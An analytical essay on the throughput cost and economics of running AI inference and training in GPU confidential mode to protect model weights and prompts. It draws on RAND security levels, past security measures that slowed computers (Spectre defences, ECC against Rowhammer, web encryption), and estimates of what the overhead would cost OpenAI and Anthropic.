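This is about 400 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes of text per token. Asad and Grunseid's eight B200s produced 2,372 tokens a second in confidential mode with a much smaller model. The limit would keep such a server at about a sixth of its capacity, and a protected installation can be a whole data centre. Compressing the text would help, and a larger model would get a proportionally higher limit. RAND says the threshold needs more research and that its experts argued heatedly about rate limits. But a developer who aimed for SL4 as written would worry much more about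 the output limit than about the 5% or 10% of performance lost to confidential mode on a patched server.

### What developers say about protecting weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper is the most detailed statement that a leading developer has contributed to. It sets out principles and risks but does not say that Claude runs in confidential mode. It covers only inference, and warns that an insecure backup of the weights elsewhere could defeat the whole system. It suggests that developers of models with dangerous capabilities might want to keep the weights secret even from themselves, from the start of training.

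Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) announced the paper in similar terms. It called confidential computing a "promising technology" for securing weights and looked forward to companies deploying powerful models under such guarantees. This wording suggests that the system was not yet in service.

The tighter security measures Anthropic announced for its most capable models in May 2025 included another kind of protection, limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These resemble RAND's rate limits, although Anthropic did not adopt the 5% figure. Bandwidth limits make stealing a large file slow and conspicuous, and a generous limit need not slow the accelerators.

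In 2024, OpenAI called for accelerators that could prove their identity and receive weights encrypted specifically for them. Confidential mode does something close to this, but OpenAI presented these features as something the industry needed to develop. OpenAI does not appear to have said since then that its own services work this way.

Google has come closest to using confidential mode for the weights of a leading model. In 2025, NVIDIA announced that enterprises could run Gemini on their own premises, using Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. The mode protects the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data from outsiders, and Google's model from unauthorised access. Google has a strong reason to protect the weights there because the machine is in someone else's building, whereas in its own data centres it already controls the staff, physical access and the host software.

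Little is publicly known about how secure the laboratories are overall. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to make SL5 possible for American laboratories. In *Security*, a talk published on 30 May 2025, she estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were well below this. She stressed that none of this was public.

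If Thiergart was right, few developers would have been using confidential computing to protect weights in mid-2025, since RAND introduces it only at SL4. Her estimate is more than a year old, and developers have had much stronger reasons to invest in security since then. She also listed whether inference can continue at all at SL5 as an open question. RAND's answer depends on HSM-like devices that have yet to appear.

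### Why others have not adopted it

Operators rarely cite speed as a reason for leaving out encryption. It appears only once in the public statements and reports discussed here, to explain why NVIDIA left one part of the system, NVLink, unencrypted on Hopper. Apple's reported trouble with speed concerned its own chips. RAND and Thiergart worry more about productivity and the pace of research than about throughput.

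This is weak evidence that speed doesn't matter, because a company has little reason to announce that it considered a security measure and found it too slow. NVIDIA's marketing also suggests that customers ask about speed. NVIDIA promises security that "won't slow you down" in one article and claims "performance comparable to unencrypted models" on its product page. Le Monde Informatique's July 2026 interview, *Entretien Dion Harris, directeur HPC et IA pour l'industrie chez Nvidia*, has a headline promising deployment without any effect on performance, which is more than NVIDIA's own measurements support.

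Lack of interest may have mattered more. The introduction to the same interview says that, until recently, few people cared about locking models down. Harris, a senior director at NVIDIA, now expects demand from companies that keep their data on their own premises. He says 70% of all data is held outside the cloud but gives no source.

Hardware is a harder obstacle to overcome. NVIDIA's confidential mode works only on NVIDIA's GPUs, and several of the largest services run partly or wholly on other chips. Google serves Gemini mainly from TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as GPUs. These companies cannot switch their whole service to confidential mode by changing a setting, however low the overhead. The TPU 8tx may remove this obstacle for part of Google's fleet.

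Confidential mode also takes away the debugging and profiling tools that engineers use every day. Engineers can still profile on ordinary servers, but a fault that occurs only in confidential mode, such as a blocked copy, is hard to trace. Research suffers too, because RAND's recommendations forbid full access to the weights from SL3 upwards, and RAND points out that popular software for debugging and studying a model's internals gives users that access.

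The engineering work requires much more than patching a serving program. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so much outside code, and expects that a laboratory would have to make a major effort to secure them or build its own. Apple's list of extra protections gives an idea of how much work is involved. Having auditors approve each version in advance could burden a developer that changes its serving software every week more than a 5% slowdown would.

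Hiding prompts from the operator also makes it harder for AI developers to monitor misuse. RAND asks laboratories at SL3 to look for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or copy its abilities, partly by having people review samples of the traffic. A service that cannot read its users' prompts can still run automatic filters inside the TEE, but its staff cannot review suspicious conversations. A developer that only wants to protect its weights from the cloud company avoids this problem because it can still read the prompts.

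Finally, a security team may reasonably doubt that confidential mode is the best use of its time. An attacker who can bribe an employee, or find a second copy of the weights on a badly protected server, does not need to break into an accelerator. RAND makes the same point about neglected copies, and advises organisations to complete one security level before investing in the next, unless they have to reach several levels within a few years. If a laboratory was still working towards SL3, as Thiergart believed most were in 2025, it would have been sensible to postpone confidential mode even if it had not slowed inference.

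## What happened to earlier security measures that slowed computers?

Operators have had to choose between speed and security before. In four well-documented cases, the protection slowed computers by between under 1% and about half. Encryption of web traffic became nearly universal. Linux developers cut back one defence within two weeks of a complaint about the slowdown it caused, and Canonical and Intel agreed to drop another. Error correction in graphics memory stayed optional until newer memory chips came with it built in.

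### Meltdown, Spectre and Linux

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that affected most of the world's computers. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its caches that an attacker can use to work out secret data. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system kernel's memory, while Spectre let an attacker make another program expose its own data.

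Linux turned on defences against both Meltdown and Spectre by default. The Meltdown defence hides most of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs, so the processor has to switch memory maps every time a program calls the kernel. This slows down programs that call the kernel constantly, such as databases, but hardly affects programs that mostly calculate. Developers countered one form of Spectre by replacing a type of jump instruction with a slower sequence that attackers can't redirect. Administrators could switch off either defence with a start-up option. Later Intel processors don't have the Meltdown flaw, and Linux leaves that defence off on them, so its slowdown disappeared as owners replaced their machines.

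Nearly a year after Spectre was disclosed, Linux still couldn't always stop one program from using it against another, as Corbet (2018) explained in *Taming STIBP*. Part of the problem was simultaneous multithreading (SMT), in which two threads share one processor core and the circuits that predict its next jumps. A processor update added STIBP, which stops one thread from influencing the other's predictions. Kernel developers turned it on for every program in test versions of Linux 4.20 and copied the change into older, stable versions.

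On 18 November 2018, Linux's creator objected in *STIBP by default.. Revert?* (Torvalds, 2018) that performance fell by 50% on some loads and that nobody had mentioned this when discussing the change. He argued that it would be better to switch off SMT, as the people who cared most about security already did. He wanted a default "that doesn't kill performance", with a single warning and an option for anyone who preferred the protection. Another developer conceded in *Re: STIBP by default.. Revert?* (2018) that leaving out the performance figures had been an oversight.

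In a second message that day, Torvalds asked for an end to the unconditional default, not for the code to be deleted, because STIBP was "clearly way more expensive than people were told". Ten days later, a patch by Gleixner (2018), *x86/speculation*, limited the protection to programs that request it. Phoronix's *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance* adds that sandboxed programs also get it, and that speed returned to normal in the site's own tests. Maintainers had meanwhile removed STIBP from the stable versions 4.19.4 and 4.14.83, according to Slashdot's *Two Linux Kernels Revert Performance-Killing Spectre Patches*.

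Another patch also titled *x86/speculation* (Chen, 2018) turns off STIBP on processors with enhanced IBRS, a newer hardware defence that makes STIBP redundant. The patch note gives no measurements, and enhanced IBRS may itself slow the processor.

The 50% figure is a worst case, and most programs probably lost much less. But Torvalds complained about the missing information as well as the slowdown. If the developers had published the figures first, they might have chosen the narrower default from the start.

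### The defence that Canonical and Intel dropped

Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use Intel GPUs for general calculation, had its own defences against Spectre, separate from those in the Linux kernel. In 2025 Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, decided to build its copy of the runtime without the runtime's own defences.

The reported gain was up to 20%. Wccftech's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel GPU Security Mitigations To Improve Graphics Performance* traces this number to a report on Launchpad, Canonical's bug tracker, so it is not an independent benchmark. A 20% gain from removing a defence means the defence had reduced performance by about 17% (1 − 1/1.2).

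Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025) quotes Canonical as saying that the kernel already protected against Spectre and that the Compute Runtime would warn anyone running a modified kernel without that protection. Canonical's and Intel's security teams therefore agreed that the second layer of protection no longer did enough to justify the slowdown. Bruce Schneier, the security specialist who runs the site, agreed. But Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance* described the remaining risk as unknown.

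The decision affected only calculation on Intel GPUs and left the kernel's defences in place, so it was narrower than some of the headlines suggest. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* quotes a Phoronix report that Intel had already left the GPU defences out of its own ready-made packages because of the slowdown.

Users had little say in whether these defences were added or removed, because developers include or omit them when compiling the software and most people install whatever their supplier has compiled. Anyone who wanted the defences back would have to compile the package themselves.

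### Error correction against Rowhammer

The third case involves NVIDIA GPUs and AI models, so it is the closest comparison to confidential mode. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program activates the same row many thousands of times in quick succession, which can make charge leak from the neighbouring rows and flip their bits.

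Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory. They flipped only eight bits in the four memory banks they tested, but flipping the most significant bit in the exponent of a single weight cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1%. The attacker has to share the GPU with the victim, as customers do when a cloud company divides a card's time among them. Confidential mode prevents this version of the attack because it gives the whole GPU to one virtual machine.

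Error-correcting code (ECC) was already available as a defence. It adds a few check bits to each block of data, so the GPU can repair one flipped bit and detect two. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed machine-learning applications by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. It also took up 6.5% of memory according to the paper, or 6.25% according to the researchers' website. The website's figure is more likely to be right, because a later paper from the same group, *GPUThor* by Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), reports that these cards appear to store 2 bytes of code for every 32 bytes of data (2/32 = 6.25%). On a 48 GB card, that is about 3 GB.

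The codes add 6.25% to memory traffic, which should reduce useful bandwidth by about 6%, but the worst measured loss was twice that. The A6000 keeps its codes in a separate region of memory, so it probably has to make extra reads to fetch them.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to enable ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists seven product families covered by the advice, including Hopper and Blackwell, and notes that nobody was known to be using the attack. ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps* gives a similar list under the heading "Vulnerable GPUs", which overstates the evidence, because the researchers had flipped bits only on the A6000. They had also tried an A100, which uses HBM, and found no bit flips.

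Whether a GPU runs with ECC depends mostly on its memory:

- GDDR6 cards such as the A6000 leave ECC off unless the owner turns it on.
- The HBM in the H100 and B100 corrects errors inside the memory chips by default.
- GDDR7 does the same. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum says in *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell datacentrum ECC OFF* that it is always on and lacks the performance cost of the older cards.

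That user was answering a data-centre customer who had always turned ECC off for rendering and asked how to do the same on the new card. The customer would apparently have turned this protection off again if the hardware had allowed it.

Many operators of older cards did not follow NVIDIA's advice. *GPUBreach* (2026), a later Rowhammer paper, found two cloud companies renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, and attributes this to the speed and memory lost when ECC is on. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the researchers, not the companies, which the paper does not name. The GPUThor researchers rented three other models from a provider that gave them no way to turn ECC on. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, by contrast, customers can switch ECC off.

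At least one operator that had not been worried about attacks decided to enable ECC for reliability. In *Impact of enabling ECC on power and performance*, another forum thread, a company with more than 500 RTX 8000 cards reports that one of them was producing wrong results. Turning on ECC revealed a series of double-bit errors, and the company decided to enable it on every card. It decided this before it knew how much ECC would slow the cards, which it was asking the forum.

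ECC has since stopped being a sufficient defence. GPUThor hammers memory in a more concentrated pattern and flips up to 23,500 times as many bits per gigabyte as GPUHammer. On an A6000 with ECC on, it caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each such error forces a reset. It also gave an ordinary program full control of the host. The A6000 was the only card on which the researchers could enable ECC, so the paper demonstrates this takeover with ECC on for that model alone, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says it worked on all four. The researchers found no flips on the HBM cards they tested.

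An operator who accepted a slowdown of up to 10% in 2025 was therefore only partly protected a year later. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a notice to research computing centres, says NVIDIA now advises operators to combine ECC with the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of host memory a device can reach, and to review how they share GPUs between customers. The Next Web points out that providers make money by renting out shared GPU time, so giving each customer a separate card would raise prices. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction, but expect it to use more memory and bandwidth.

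### Encrypting web traffic

Websites used to encrypt only passwords and payments, and sent everything else as plain text that anybody on the same network could read. The protocol that encrypts web traffic, first called SSL and now TLS, begins each new connection with a processor-intensive calculation to agree on a key. The server then encrypts the data with a method that takes much less processor time. A visitor who reads one page and leaves therefore requires far more processor time per page than one who stays for an hour.

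An early study, *Performance Analysis of TLS Web Servers*, found that whether special hardware was worth buying depended on how often visitors resumed an earlier session. Accelerator cards for the calculation that opens a connection helped online shops, where few visitors did so. Sites where visitors often resumed sessions were better off with a faster ordinary processor.

Network engineers still considered full encryption expensive in 2008. In *Re: https* (2008), an exchange on the North American Network Operators Group mailing list, Matthew Petach predicted that Gmail would find it "challenging and painful" as it gained users, and that the cost would often outgrow the revenue. The reply pointed to server processors with built-in encryption circuits. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher, described a designer who wanted to encrypt his site but would have had to spend ten times as much on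 the whole system. Sam (2008) answered that his company handled encryption with special hardware in front of its web servers, and kept long-lasting connections behind it to avoid setting them up repeatedly.

Gmail began encrypting everything by default in January 2010. According to ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010), written by a Google engineer, the change required no additional machines or special hardware. On the servers that handled users' connections, encryption used less than 1% of processor time, less than 10 KB of memory per connection and less than 2% of network traffic.

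Google's figures don't prove Bellovin's designer wrong, because he had in mind a site with very short visits, while Gmail's users tend to stay connected. Processors had also become much faster since the early estimates. Google had an interest in promoting encryption and published only its own measurements, but it had to pay for the machines, so it had little reason to deceive itself.

Some people still believed encryption was expensive after evidence to the contrary had appeared. In 2013, an engineer on the same mailing list recalled hearing that encrypting Google's web search would take hundreds of processors. Niels (2013) replied "False" and quoted the Gmail figures. The estimate and the Gmail figures could both be right, since one per cent of 50,000 processors is 500, which a company that large may still consider a small expense.

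A small slowdown did not make encryption universal by itself. Most websites stayed unencrypted for years after Google published its results, and several other things had to change:

- In October 2010, a free browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone on an open wireless network take over other people's accounts on popular sites. This made the danger obvious to people who knew nothing about encryption.
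- Processors with dedicated instructions for AES, the usual method of encrypting the data, became common after 2010. They made encryption cheaper still, although Gmail had managed without special hardware.
- At the end of 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates, the signed files that a site needs to prove its identity. Site owners had previously had to buy and renew them, which for a small site was probably a bigger obstacle than processor time.
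- In July 2018, Google's Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted site "Not secure". An owner who did nothing now risked losing visitors.

### What separated the measures that stayed

| Measure | Reported overhead | Who could switch it off | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding kernel memory (Meltdown) | Varies with calls to the kernel | Administrator | Remains the default on affected processors |
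| STIBP for every program | Up to 50% | Administrator | Now limited to programs that request it or run in a sandbox |
| Spectre defences in Intel's Compute Runtime | Up to 17% | Whoever compiles the software | Canonical and Intel leave them out |
| ECC on GDDR6 cards | 3–10% | Owner, cloud company or customer | Often off; always on in GDDR7 |
| Encryption of Gmail | Under 1% of processor time | Website owner | Encryption became standard across the web |

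The size of the slowdown explains the outcomes at the two ends of the table. Nobody defended a 50% loss for every user, and a loss below 1% was easy to accept. Size explains much less about the cases in between. Some cloud companies left ECC off to avoid losing 10% or less, while operators kept the Meltdown defence enabled on machines where it noticeably slowed some programs.

These cases divide more clearly by whether another protection covered the same threat. STIBP's critics could point out that cautious users had already turned off SMT, and Canonical could rely on the kernel's protections. An affected processor had no comparable protection without its Meltdown defence, and a website had no substitute for encryption. ECC fits this pattern less well. Giving each customer a separate card would stop one customer from corrupting another's data, but the companies that left ECC off did not necessarily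 do that.

Defaults affected which protections people used. The same cards ran with or without ECC in different clouds, depending on the provider's settings, and Ubuntu users got whichever build of Compute Runtime Canonical had compiled. But defaults also reflect other people's judgement about performance. Linux developers changed the STIBP default because of the slowdown, so the default doesn't independently explain what happened to STIBP.

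Public demonstrations of attacks had uneven effects, and operators seem to respond more strongly to attacks that hurt their own customers than to published proof that an attack is possible. Firesheep let strangers take over accounts in cafés, and its victims could see what had happened. GPUHammer was a laboratory result, and some cloud companies still had ECC turned off the following year. Torvalds called the danger that STIBP addressed "a theoretical issue".

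It also matters whether the people who lose speed are the ones who gain protection. STIBP originally slowed every program, even on machines that never ran untrusted code, but the revised version slows mainly the programs that need it. Website owners bore the burden of encryption to protect their visitors, and gained little themselves until browsers began warning those visitors away from unencrypted sites. Customers who rent GPUs bear the loss of speed, but some providers decide for them whether to accept it, and a provider that enables ECC has less memory per card to advertise.

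In most of these cases, newer hardware eventually recovered much of the lost speed. New processors removed the Meltdown flaw, enhanced IBRS replaced STIBP, and GDDR7 corrects its own errors. But this took years, and owners had to buy new machines to benefit. GPUThor also shows that a stronger attack can require a new, slower defence after hardware has reduced the slowdown from the old one.

### How much four cases can prove

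Four cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, because several of them changed together. Encryption of web traffic succeeded when the slowdown was tiny, attacks were visible, hardware supported it and browsers pushed for it, so its success doesn't show which of these conditions was necessary. People also remember these cases because something dramatic happened. A measure that slowed computers by 5% and stayed on without argument would have left few records, and so would one that developers abandoned before release.

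The cases mainly help rule out simple predictions. Operators sometimes accept a noticeable slowdown, as they did with the Meltdown defence. They may also refuse one below 10%, as some did with ECC, even though it protected against a demonstrated attack and the manufacturer recommended it. Web encryption remained uncommon for years after its slowdown had almost disappeared.

ECC is the best guide to confidential mode, because many of the same companies would make the decision and the slowdown is similar to that of a patched server. But ECC protects everyone who uses a card, whether or not they asked for it, while some customers choose confidential mode because they don't trust the company that runs the machine. None of the four measures protected customers from their own supplier in this way.

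## Will commercial pressure let the cost stand?

A company that loses a share *x* of its throughput needs 1/(1 − *x*) times as many accelerators to make up for it. That means 3% more for the 3% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured on a patched eight-GPU server, 35% more for the 26% loss that Yin and Wang measured on ordinary software, and 64% more for the 39% loss on unpatched SGLang.

Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, puts OpenAI's inference bill at $8.4 billion in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. It puts OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at 33%. The table applies each overhead to the 2026 bill and to that margin, assuming that the whole cost of serving customers rises with the number of accelerators.

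| Overhead | Accelerators needed | Added to a $14.1 billion bill | Gross margin left of 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 times | $0.44 billion | 31% |
| 26% | 1.35 times | $5.0 billion | 9% |
| 39% | 1.64 times | $9.0 billion | −10% |

These figures are rough. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's entire cost of revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, which is less than Sacra's figure for inference alone, but an error of that size would not change the pattern. OpenAI could absorb the $0.44 billion cost of patched servers without much trouble. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company will spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, and $0.44 billion is 1% of that. An overhead of 39%, however, would make it lose money on every customer.

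Wider margins would make the overhead easier to absorb. According to The Decoder, OpenAI expects margins of 52% to 67% in later years. At a 60% margin, an overhead of 26% would still leave a margin of 46%.

Anthropic's accounts point the same way. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue, and that its operating loss was $693 million. A 3% overhead on all of that computing would have added $277 million to the loss, and a 26% overhead $3.1 billion. (Part of Anthropic's computing runs on chips that NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't cover, so the company could not actually have incurred the full amount.)

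### Buying more accelerators or turning customers away

A company can buy extra accelerators only if suppliers have them to sell. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI spokesman as saying that "demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today." A company short of compute has to turn customers away, so it loses the share *x* of its revenue while its bills stay the same.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* puts OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue at $36 billion. If every token earned the same, a 3% overhead would cost $1.1 billion in lost sales and a 26% overhead $9.4 billion, about twice as much as buying the accelerators. Turning customers away costs more than buying accelerators whenever the gross margin is larger than the overhead. When the overhead is larger, the company would lose money by buying accelerators to serve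 those customers.

The actual loss would be smaller, because a company short of capacity would reduce service for free users first. Tom's Hardware reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. OpenAI could give free users a smaller model or a lower limit and keep serving paying users. It would still lose some revenue, since some free users later subscribe.

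By the end of 2026 accelerators had become easier to get. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays that report, cites an unnamed executive who says multi-year rents for some of NVIDIA's best chips had fallen by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Tracked hourly rates fell much less. The B200 rate fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and the B300 rate fell from $7.72 in late October to $7.19, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Mint connects the surplus to an American rule that restricts overseas data centres with Chinese customers, which would make it a one-off. But The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers also see AI start-ups trying to offload servers they had rented for themselves.

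For a company with idle servers under contract, confidential mode costs almost nothing until demand returns. The scarcity argument was therefore strong in 2025 and weaker by December 2026, though a few weeks of falling rents are limited evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still thinks the world has built far too little computing capacity.

### When the protection pays for itself

A company that looks only at its own accounts should adopt confidential mode when

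extra revenue + (fall in the yearly chance of theft × the company's loss from a theft) > added cost.

Extra revenue comes from customers who pay more for the protection or would not buy without it. The added cost includes extra accelerators or lost sales, and the engineers who adapt the software.

If OpenAI raised prices to cover the whole cost of the overhead, the increase would be modest on patched servers. Inference costs the company 39% of its revenue based on the 2026 projections, or 67% based on its 2025 margin. A gap this wide suggests that the $14.1 billion projection is out of date. Across that range, a 3% overhead would require prices to rise by 1% to 2%, and a 26% overhead by 14% to 24%. Those increases assume that every customer pays. If the company ran everything in confidential mode but only customers who care about privacy paid for it, and they accounted for a tenth of revenue,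 they would have to pay 12% to 21% more to cover even a 3% overhead.

Most providers that sell confidential inference today protect only the servers used by customers who pay for privacy, which is much cheaper than protecting every server. This protects those customers' prompts, which go only to the protected servers, but not the model's weights. Every server that runs the model holds a copy of the weights, so a thief can steal them from an unprotected one. The money customers pay for privacy therefore won't also pay for securing the weights.

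Protecting the weights everywhere also means protecting training, where the overhead is larger. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026. At the 10% to 12% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured on eight GPUs, confidential mode would add $3.6 to $4.4 billion, eight to ten times the cost for patched inference. This estimate is probably too low for the largest training runs, which span thousands of servers, because confidential mode stops GPUs from exchanging data directly with a network card. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of training across servers without that direct exchange.

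The second term in the rule is hard to estimate. It counts only thefts that the mode would prevent, which excludes an employee copying the weights from a backup. Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, probably including other laboratories that train models on Claude's answers. That is $1.7 to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion Anthropic took in over nine months. Encrypting the hardware doesn't prevent this kind of copying, and a competitor who can learn from the answers has less need to steal the weights.

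### Harm that falls on outsiders

Most of what worries security researchers about model theft falls outside the company's own loss. RAND separates the commercial motive for securing a model from "the security and interests of the broader public", and says that sufficient security will take much more investment than companies are on track to make. Thiergart likewise says that a theft gives away expensive intellectual property, but sees far greater harm in the thief being able to remove the model's safeguards and use it for anything. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reports that his group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

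Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft would cost the company $20 billion and everybody else $200 billion. If confidential mode costs $0.44 billion a year and brings in no extra revenue, the company should adopt it only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 2.2 percentage points (0.44/20). If everybody's losses are counted, a reduction of 0.2 points is enough (0.44/220). If confidential mode instead costs $5.0 billion a year, the thresholds are 25 points and 2.3 points.

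Between the two thresholds, the protection is worth having but the company loses money on it. Nobody knows by how many points confidential mode reduces the risk, and an attacker who can't get into the servers may try another route. Any single measure is unlikely to reduce the risk by 25 points a year, so the second term alone probably couldn't justify the cost on unadapted software. It might on patched inference servers, if the developer had already closed the easier routes.

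A company can choose to consider losses that would fall on others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors could not easily force them to choose the cheaper option. But the duty to balance these interests leaves the choice of security measures to the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, so the filing may understate the costs the founders would accept.

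### Why companies might refuse

Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, gives the most developed argument that the market won't pay. He thinks ordinary incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. In February 2024 he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget. He calls the result a "tragedy of the commons" because a company that spends that much falls behind competitors that don't, and a state can then steal a model from one of those competitors.

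His guess covers guards, staff vetting and new hardware as well as encryption, and he admits it is not well calibrated. Confidential mode would use only a small part of the guessed amount on patched servers, but it could use all of it with unadapted software, because a 26% overhead requires 35% more accelerators.

Asad and Grunseid, who sell confidential inference, agree that there is a limit, and write that most operators would choose economics over confidentiality if protection halved throughput. They offer no survey or sales figures to support this, and the rest of their paper argues that the overhead is far below that limit. Their prediction is still plausible, because halving throughput would double OpenAI's cost of serving customers, which already takes two-thirds of revenue.

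Customers also can't see what they are buying, because an answer from a confidential server looks the same as any other, apart from arriving slightly later. In a survey commissioned by Fortanix (2026), 93% of people in charge of AI knew that ordinary encryption does not protect data during processing, but only half could fully verify that their data was protected during inference. Fortanix is a security company that sells such protection, so the survey is hardly neutral. If it is roughly right, a provider could promise privacy, leave confidential mode off, and still charge half of its customers the same price as an honest competitor. Attestation is meant to prevent this, but it helps only customers who check the report or pay somebody to check it.

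Protecting weights is even less visible to customers. They gain nothing directly when the provider's model stays secret, so they have little reason to pay for it.

### Why companies might pay

Most of the people who argue that customers will pay for confidential computing sell it, but some of them are now spending their own money in the expectation that customers will. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes how Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, added confidential computing to a product that gives each customer a separate system. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud company can read the customer's data, and it plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check that the software doesn't log or export the data.

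Kerner connects the timing to public disputes over what data OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had accessed and kept. He cites a report that fears about data led NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen to restrict their use of Anthropic's models. If customers of that size would otherwise hold back, confidential mode gains the seller the whole sale, which is worth far more than a premium of a few per cent. Anthropic has more than 1,900 customers who each spent at least $1 million in a year, according to The Indian Express, and each is big enough to make demands.

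Regulated companies have the clearest reason to accept the cost. VAST Data says that customers in banking, health care and government are often not allowed to send their data to an outside AI service, and that developers will not send their weights to a machine they don't trust. Its DataEnclave product, announced in September 2026, decrypts the data and the weights only after attestation, and each party keeps its own keys. Fortanix makes the same argument for sites with no internet connection.

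Like the companies GitLab hopes to reach through Privatemode, these buyers may have no faster option, so they could accept even a 26% overhead. Neither company's announcement gives prices or sales, and it's hard to tell from a list of partners how many customers have bought anything. SC Media's *What CISOs need to know about Confidential Computing in 2026* calls the technology a must-have for sensitive work but gives no figure for its overhead.

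Developers may also want to protect their weights from the companies that rent them accelerators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes an agreement under which Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing on NVIDIA GPUs. SpaceXAI also develops Grok, which competes with Claude, so Anthropic's models will run on machines that a competitor controls. Confidential mode would cost Anthropic about $96 million a month there at a 3% overhead and $1.1 billion at 26%. A contract that forbids SpaceXAI from looking at the weights is much cheaper and may be enough against a known company that Anthropic could sue, but it would not protect the weights from a spy on SpaceXAI's staff.

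Patched software strengthens all of these arguments. A company that sells to hospitals might accept almost any overhead, but a developer that wants to protect its weights everywhere will probably do so only if it loses no more than a few per cent of performance. Whether the patches reach ordinary releases of vLLM and SGLang therefore matters more for protecting weights than for protecting privacy.

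### Do falling prices swallow the cost?

AI gets cheaper so quickly that an overhead of a few per cent might seem too small to matter. At the low end of an estimate that Gundlach and others published in November 2025, the price of a given level of capability falls fivefold a year. The number of weeks of progress that would make up for an overhead *x* is then

52 × ln(1/(1 − *x*)) ÷ ln 5.

This gives about one week for 3%, ten weeks for 26% and sixteen weeks for 39%.

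Recent prices are consistent with that pace. NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May (Observer, *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, 2026). If that took six months, prices were falling about sixfold a year. However, her figure is for tokens in general, so part of the fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models.

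Falling prices mean that confidential inference is unlikely to stay unaffordable for anyone who can wait a few months. By this calculation, a hospital with a fixed set of records to summarise that could just afford to do it on an ordinary server in September can afford to do it on a confidential server by early December, even with a 26% overhead.

Falling costs don't help a provider with competitors, because the competitors' costs fall at the same rate. A provider with a 26% overhead that is ten weeks behind this year will still be ten weeks behind next year, and a customer who compares prices on the same day sees the full difference. The lag could grow for a while whenever a new optimisation, such as overlapped scheduling, helps only ordinary servers at first.

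A lower price per token does not mean a smaller bill either. Kress also said that customers renewing contracts for old Hopper GPUs had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and that rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction. Until the surplus in November, each accelerator-hour lost to confidential mode was becoming more expensive, even as the tokens it could have produced became cheaper. Total spending is growing too. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. If confidential mode reduced the capacity this buys by 3%, replacing the lost capacity would add $26 billion. At 26%, it would add $301 billion, more than the $278 billion shortfall that the company forecasts for those years.

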